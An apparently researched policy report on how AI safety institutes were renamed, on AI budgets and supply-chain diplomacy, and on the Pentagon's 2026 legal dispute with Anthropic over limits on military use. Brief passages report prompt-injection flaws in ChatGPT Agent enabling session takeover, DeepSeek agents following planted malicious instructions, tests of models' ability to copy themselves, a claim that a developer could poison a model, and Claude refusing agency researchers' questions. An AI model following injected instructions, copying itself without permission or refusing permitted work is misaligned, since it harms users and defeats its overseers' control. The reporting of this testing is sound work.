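| British | Bias and discrimination | Part of testing for effects on society | Dropped |
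| British | Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | A new team with the Home Office |
| American | Scope | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| American | Testing American models | By voluntary agreement | Kept |
| American | Testing foreign models | No specific task | Added, including searches for hidden back doors and foreign influence |
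| American | Work abroad | A shared science of AI safety | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products |

Neither institute gained the power to compel a company to submit a model.

Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", although his department announced at the same time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The two statements may be almost compatible, because bias had been a small part of the institute's work, which was mostly on dangerous capabilities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle presented the new name as a way to help economic growth and to protect against hostile states and criminals.

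In the United States, the change began before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a revised agreement, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the work expected of them and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. When Lutnick announced the new centre, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he made national-security testing the centre's main technical job.

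Both institutes continued the same kind of testing under their new names. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that they had examined its Claude Opus 4 model before release for biological risks, cyber risks and the ability to act autonomously. In September OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a known method of making a model ignore its instructions could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also looked for ways around the product's safeguards against biological misuse. These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish.

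As part of its new task, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. This result is useful to any company choosing a model, but Lutnick presented the study as proof of American superiority. CAISI has a conflict of interest because it is told both to measure foreign products and to promote domestic ones, so outsiders have reason to repeat such a test before relying on it.

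### The American AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which combines deregulation, military adoption and model testing. Its aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Bruun and colleagues divide it into three pillars: faster innovation, new data centres and chip factories, and leadership in diplomacy and security.

The White House put deregulation first. It told agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, arguing that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Agencies that award AI funding were also to consider whether a state's AI laws might make the funding less effective. The White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

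The same pillar covers military adoption. The document states that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military lead. The White House proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, training for staff, and agreements to give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

Testing for dangerous capabilities appears mainly under the third pillar, alongside export controls and diplomacy. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and with other agencies on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It was also to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' models used in the American economy. The White House did not propose to require developers to take part, or to let officials delay a release after a bad result. It also encouraged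 developers to publish model weights, which makes safeguards easier to remove.

America's AI Action Plan links military adoption to safety research. Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and the plan states that this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake". It therefore proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling models, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. A safety researcher might have asked for the same programme to keep a civilian model from deceiving its operators. Military demand thus provided a reason to fund safety research in a document that was otherwise hostile to safety rules.

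### Did "security" save the work or shrink it?

Defenders of the new vocabulary can point to how vulnerable the American institute was in early 2025. Trump had revoked the order behind much of its work, its director left in February, and Reuters reported that its staff would not travel to Paris with Vance. Republicans associated "AI safety" with censorship and with Biden, but they did not object to testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The institute kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under its new name, received new tasks in the July plan and signed further testing agreements in 2026. Nobody can know whether it would have closed without the change, but it had few other ways to make itself useful to the new government.

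That argument is weaker for Britain. Labour had a large majority, had kept the institute when it took office and had no plans to abolish it. Kyle may have wanted to reassure Washington or investors, but he did not need to protect the institute from hostile ministers.

Critics reply that security covers less than safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to removing bias from the remit, since biased systems can do serious harm when police forces or welfare offices rely on them. Focusing on adversaries can also leave out accidents. If an AI agent in a hospital misread an instruction and deleted a week of test results, the case would fall outside every example in CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks", because no enemy or criminal caused it.

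In Britain the narrowing was limited, and the institute still studied risks that can arise without a foreign adversary. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, covered the use of chatbots for emotional support and tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself without permission. The success rate on those tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, although the testers doubted that models could yet copy themselves in real conditions. The American centre's focus changed more, from public safety and individual rights to weapons, cyberattacks and Chinese models.

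Defence and intelligence agencies gained influence from both changes, but they were already involved. In November 2024, under Biden, the American institute set up a taskforce on testing for national-security risks that included the Pentagon and the NSA. There is also no sign that these agencies asked for the main deletion, the study of bias. The Pentagon's 2020 principles require AI to be "equitable", meaning that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The demand to stop studying bias came from Trump's political movement, which regarded that research as a cover for left-wing views.

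## 2025–2026: public money, computing power and supply chains

The American testing centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build computing centres for its own AI. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because Congress had not approved the Pentagon's request by mid-November and computing centres cost far more than a team of testers. Budgets are still good evidence of a government's priorities, as long as one knows who is paying and whether the money has been paid.

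### Public money and announced investment

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), correctly counts Stargate as private investment. Although Trump announced the money, Congress did not appropriate it.

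Private companies also spend far more than governments. Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported that the same four companies planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. The Pentagon's $46 billion would be about 6% of the 2026 figure.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in Paris in February 2025 that the EU's InvestAI programme would "mobilise" €200 billion of public and private money. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total. The other €50 billion was to be public, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The Commission planned to take the first public money from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe.

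China's central government often supports companies by buying shares through state funds. A national AI fund started in January 2025 with capital of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. The money is public, but a fund may take years to invest it and aims to earn it back. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou had also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

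In its June 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan over several years. It also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, ten months after shelving an earlier version of the project. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for a five-year AI programme, including 45.6 billion for computing and 0.2 billion for "safe and trusted AI".

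The American government is increasing research funding for AI while reducing it for other science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027.

| Government | Amount | Year | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $46.0 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Pentagon request | Computing centres for military AI; not approved |
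| United States | $2.9 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Pentagon request | Military AI projects, mostly classified; not approved |
| United States | $74.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Pentagon request | Drones, counter-drone weapons and other autonomous systems; not approved |
| United States | $5 billion | 2026 | Kovac | AI in government-backed research; pledged |
| United States | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | FedScoop | CAISI's budget; received |
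| United States | $500 billion | 2025, over four years | Egan and colleagues | Stargate; private |
| China | 60 billion yuan | 2025 | Fund's registered capital | Shares in AI companies |
| China | 344 billion yuan | 2024 | Fund's registered capital | Shares in chip companies |
| EU | €50 billion | 2025 | Commission announcement | Public part of InvestAI, some from existing programmes |
| EU | €150 billion | 2025 | Commission announcement | Private pledges counted in InvestAI |
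| EU | About €1 billion a year | 2021–2027 | European Defence Fund | All joint defence research, of which AI is a part |
| Britain | £2 billion | 2025 | Spending review | The national AI plan, over several years |
| Britain | More than £1 billion | 2025 | Strategic Defence Review | A digital network linking sensors to weapons, over several years |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees | 2024 | Cabinet decision | Civilian AI programme, over five years |

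These amounts cannot be added up. They cover different periods, and they mix grants, share purchases, requests and promises.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon asked for about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, and wanted $350 billion of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. That $350 billion includes the $46 billion for computing. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) said that military units had been buying clusters of AI chips piecemeal, and criticised this as inefficient and too expensive. It proposed large government-owned centres at home and abroad, some of them beside regional military commands, and smaller computers in containers for use in the field. Part of the money would go to sites that contractors own and run.

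The Pentagon also asked for $500 million for projects in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance, and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". The details of the $2.4 billion request are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if any, would pay for testing. DefenseScoop reported a request of close to $30 billion for AI Arsenal, which would cover military supercomputers and the buildings and power to run them. That sum may be part of the $46 billion, so adding the two could count the same machines twice.

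Drones and other autonomous systems account for even more. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", including defences against enemy drones, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Pilots steer many of these aircraft by radio, so only part of the spending is on AI. Most of the growth would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's budget at $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and the request for fiscal 2027 at $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

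Congress has offered much less money. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that House appropriators gave the group $1 billion and called the plan to fund major purchases through reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators offered the group an additional $3 billion and moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

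In July House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections. On 12 November Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full package before Democrats took control of Congress in January, and blamed Democrats for the resistance. But the biggest obstacles had come from his own party, according to Mesa (2026) in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. These reports describe disputes about budget procedure and cost, not AI safety.

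### Testing budgets and defence budgets

Comparing the American centre's budget with military spending gives very different ratios, depending on which figures one uses.

| Defence figure | Testing centre's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous warfare group, fiscal 2026: $225.9 million | Fiscal 2026 budget: $10 million | 23 to 1 |
| The same group in the House bill for 2027: $1 billion | Annual funding in a separate House bill: $20 million | 50 to 1 |
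| Pentagon's AI requests for 2027, without drones: $48.9 billion | The same House bill: $20 million | 2,445 to 1 |
| The same requests: $48.9 billion | Amount the bill's sponsor thinks necessary: $100 million | 489 to 1 |

The first ratio is the most reliable because it compares two budgets for the same year. It probably understates the gap, since many other Pentagon offices also spend money on AI. The third and fourth ratios overstate the gap because Congress had not approved the request.

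A high ratio would not in itself prove neglect. Egan and colleagues estimate that a well-funded centre would cost $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. If Congress granted all of this, the Pentagon's AI requests would still be more than 800 times as large. A better test is whether the centre can do its job on $10 million, and Egan and colleagues argue that it needs more to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan.

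The centre obtained a further $10 million in 2024 from a federal fund for modernising government technology, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025 its parent agency had received almost 60% of the money and repaid 20%. Egan and colleagues could not establish whether the repayments came out of the original $10 million budget.

Support for a larger budget is bipartisan. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because private employers pay testing experts much better. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the House bill, proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million a year. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need, although the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it.

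Meanwhile the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by $993 million, citing objections to programmes on diversity and climate. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* notes that Congress had largely ignored similar requests before. The centre's small budget is therefore partly due to a domestic political dispute, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for it.

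Comparing the British institute's funding with defence spending on AI would mean little, because the institute receives roughly $80 million a year, while the £1 billion in the country's defence review pays for one network over several years. China's published defence budget has no line for AI, so it can't be used for such a comparison. EU member states pay for most of their own defence, so a ratio for the EU would compare the Commission's spending with that of 27 national defence ministries.

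### Support outside the grant budget

Governments can help AI companies at little immediate cost by speeding up their permits. On 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan, Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to open federal land to them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it will need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Britain created "AI Growth Zones" with easier planning permission and help connecting to the electricity grid.

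A second order that day directed the Commerce Department to select packages of American chips, models and applications for export. Federal lenders could then offer foreign buyers loans and guarantees. The department also restricts exports, and its restrictions affected Anthropic in June 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $590 million for the department's agency that promotes exports and $414.2 million for the bureau that controls them. Both agencies deal with many products besides AI.

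Government loans can look small in a budget because only the expected losses count as spending. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that supply technologies important to defence, requested $20 billion in subsidy to support up to $200 billion of loans. Those figures imply that the government expects to lose about ten cents on each dollar it lends. The Pentagon also wants $1 billion to start a fund that would invest in technologies including AI hardware and then finance itself from the returns. In August 2025 the government took an almost 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid.

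If the Pentagon promises to buy a million drones, the manufacturer can use that promise to get a loan for a factory. Officials requested $16.9 billion for drones partly to signal such demand to industry. They also sought $23.6 billion under the Defense Production Act for loans, purchase commitments and other incentives in microelectronics and other fields. Biden had used the same Act to obtain safety reports from AI developers.

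The federal government also supports AI companies by trying to free them from state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump pursued part of the same aim by executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money.

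California's SB 53 and similar laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. But a state may hesitate to pass a new law if it expects a federal lawsuit and a smaller broadband grant. Trump complained about the cost of differing state rules and also described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He thus used a security argument to support what companies wanted for commercial reasons.

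### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. It aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could cut off a country to pressure it. China dominates the processing of several minerals that chipmakers need, but the State Department said the coalition was not meant to isolate any one country.

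Pax Silica had seven founding members (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). That month 35 countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* distinguishes between earlier American controls to keep technology from adversaries and programmes to build industries in friendly countries. Pax Silica combines the two, and Washington appears to choose members for what they can supply. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

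The American contribution is small so far. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a fund that is expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million. The State Department took the money from another fund, created by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The department wants a system that verifies where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, with a trial in Panama's ports.

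On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The governments declared that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and agreed on two kinds of asset to protect:

- sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or that could cause significant security risks if somebody transferred them without permission or misused them;
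- critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, whose disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

The first definition probably covers the weights of a frontier model. But the word "or" means a technology can qualify without any military use, if losing it would weaken a member's economy. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, leads the initiative. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he called Pax Silica "an economic security coalition" and said American security was "inseparable from our technological edge". If officials treat security and technological advantage as inseparable, readers cannot tell from the declaration whether commercial or military interests prevailed.

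All ten governments except Qatar had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier. At Bletchley they had expressed concern about losing control of the most capable models, but they did not mention that risk in San Francisco. They mentioned misuse only as one of the reasons for protecting the technology from outsiders. They did not promise to test models or to ask developers for safety information. They plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and AI security and resilience. The security and resilience group could take up model testing if its members wished.

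The declaration has no enforcement procedure, and critics already considered Pax Silica too weak. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best arrangement available. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by A News. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

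### Safety conditions

A government that offers land, loans or contracts could ask for safety tests in return, without a law on frontier AI. Biden tried this in his last week in office, when he ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department on 14 January 2025 to lease federal sites for AI data centres. Companies that leased the sites would have had to agree to work with the American AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national-security risks of models they developed or ran there. In July 2025 Trump replaced the order with one that sped up permits and still offered federal land, but dropped the testing condition.

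The condition would have added little burden for the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the institute. Any company that wanted the land would have found the condition hard to avoid, whereas a developer could withdraw from a voluntary agreement at any time. But it would not have applied to companies that built on private land, as most do.

The Trump administration does attach conditions to its support, but for other purposes. It uses broadband money to discourage state AI laws. Under the June 2026 memorandum, it also uses national-security contracts to discourage companies from restricting how the government uses their models, which directly benefits the military as a customer.

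## Early 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Trump's June 2026 rule against vendors that restrict the government's use of their models followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, but it would not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Such a dispute would have been very unlikely a few years earlier, when the leading American developers prohibited most military use of their models.

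### How developers relaxed their bans

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed those words; kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Allowed exceptions for selected government agencies, such as for analysing foreign intelligence |
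| Meta | November 2024 | No military or espionage use of its Llama models | Exempted American agencies and their contractors, and later some allies |
| Google | February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed the list of forbidden uses |

OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, which would permit work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. Google's AI leaders wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI. Meta's ban had been hard to enforce because anyone could download its models. Three days before Meta made its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. The changes also opened a large market to all four companies.

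The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. These were agreements to develop prototypes, worth up to $200 million each and $800 million combined. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. OpenAI's agreement was to run for about a year and Anthropic's for two.

Most of the public evidence about the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic was already well established in classified work. The Pentagon had given it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and since March 2025 had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed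 offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits, so compliance depended on the Pentagon. On the public version of Claude, software checks for harmful requests and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a similar monitor only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it.

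### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then negotiated by email for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

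On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to all AI suppliers. His memorandum on AI strategy ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers reported on the talks.

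Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for military systems and too important to lose.

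Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to make the military obey its terms of service. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had stopped using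 Claude.

On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close", but they did not reach a deal.

### What the designation does

Hegseth used two statutes that give the risk similar names but define it differently. Congress passed the first in 2010, fearing that foreign suppliers might slip counterfeit or malicious components into Pentagon computer systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

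| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the company from purchases for national-security systems | Exclude or remove its products from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |
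| Ruling | Unlawful (California district court, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The FASCSA designation lets the Pentagon restrict its contractors' use of Claude, which can still be sold. Suppose a manufacturer sells radios to the army and its engineers use Claude to write the software. A Pentagon contracting officer can direct the manufacturer in writing to stop using Claude on that contract and to certify that it has done so. The manufacturer has no duty to remove Claude until it receives that direction, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Even then, it may use Claude for radios it sells to fishing boats. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation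 Upheld* (2026), a law firm analysis critical of the ruling, says that whether the manufacturer may use Claude for general office work depends on the case.

If the Pentagon had simply gone elsewhere, as a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally does, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times as much, because thousands of other businesses might have to choose between Claude and the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A designation thus lets the military endanger a developer's sales to other customers, including some who have no interest in the disputed uses. Competitors writing their own rules can see how much revenue a refusal might cost them.

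Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit. It covered Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which government lawyers later conceded no statute allowed. The narrower FASCSA designation has been less damaging. It was in force on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed lawsuits in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. In the San Francisco case, Judge Lin suspended the measures Anthropic had challenged there on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial risk to one company less serious than having courts manage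 the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Pentagon regulations required the department's intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael did so while also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim once it became clear that Anthropic had no access to the installed models, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

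Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The remaining issue was whether Anthropic could be trusted, and Michael's reasons for distrusting it included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier a saboteur under the 2010 statute.

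The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague held that "any person" could pose a supply-chain risk without malicious intent, and that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents they relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation.

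Lin had discounted similar evidence. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version of Claude when it ran into refusals, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but before Hegseth acted, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as the older statute does.

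The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, whose wording differs, but they contradict each other on the motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial cause of the measures, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the measures to the company's refusal of a contract term. The posts of 27 February support both readings, since Trump and Hegseth attacked both Anthropic's ideology and its terms of service.

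The Washington ruling could affect safety work beyond this contract. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter the model after delivery. On that reasoning, the Pentagon might see a supply-chain risk in training a model to refuse some requests, a safeguard that developers use to meet their Seoul commitments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk.

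On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

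### An incomplete break

In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's share listing, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview by the partisan outlet Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record.

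The military has nevertheless found Anthropic's models hard to give up. CNBC reported that the military used them to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's NSA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government remained uneven, as the Commerce Department's export directive in June showed.

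### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Its stated limits are very close to Anthropic's. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days before the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

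The wording of OpenAI's terms may partly explain why the Pentagon accepted them despite its dispute with Anthropic. The extract that OpenAI published in February allows all lawful purposes, but forbids the Pentagon to let a model independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy, so the limit leaves it in charge. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. But if OpenAI's limits are as firm as its July summary suggests, the Pentagon could accept such limits, and its conflict with Anthropic had more to do with the company's conduct than with military need.

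### Who should decide

The government's case starts from democratic control of the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a developer's chief executive. If every supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would also face different limits depending on which model they were using.

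Michael also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to approve an exception.

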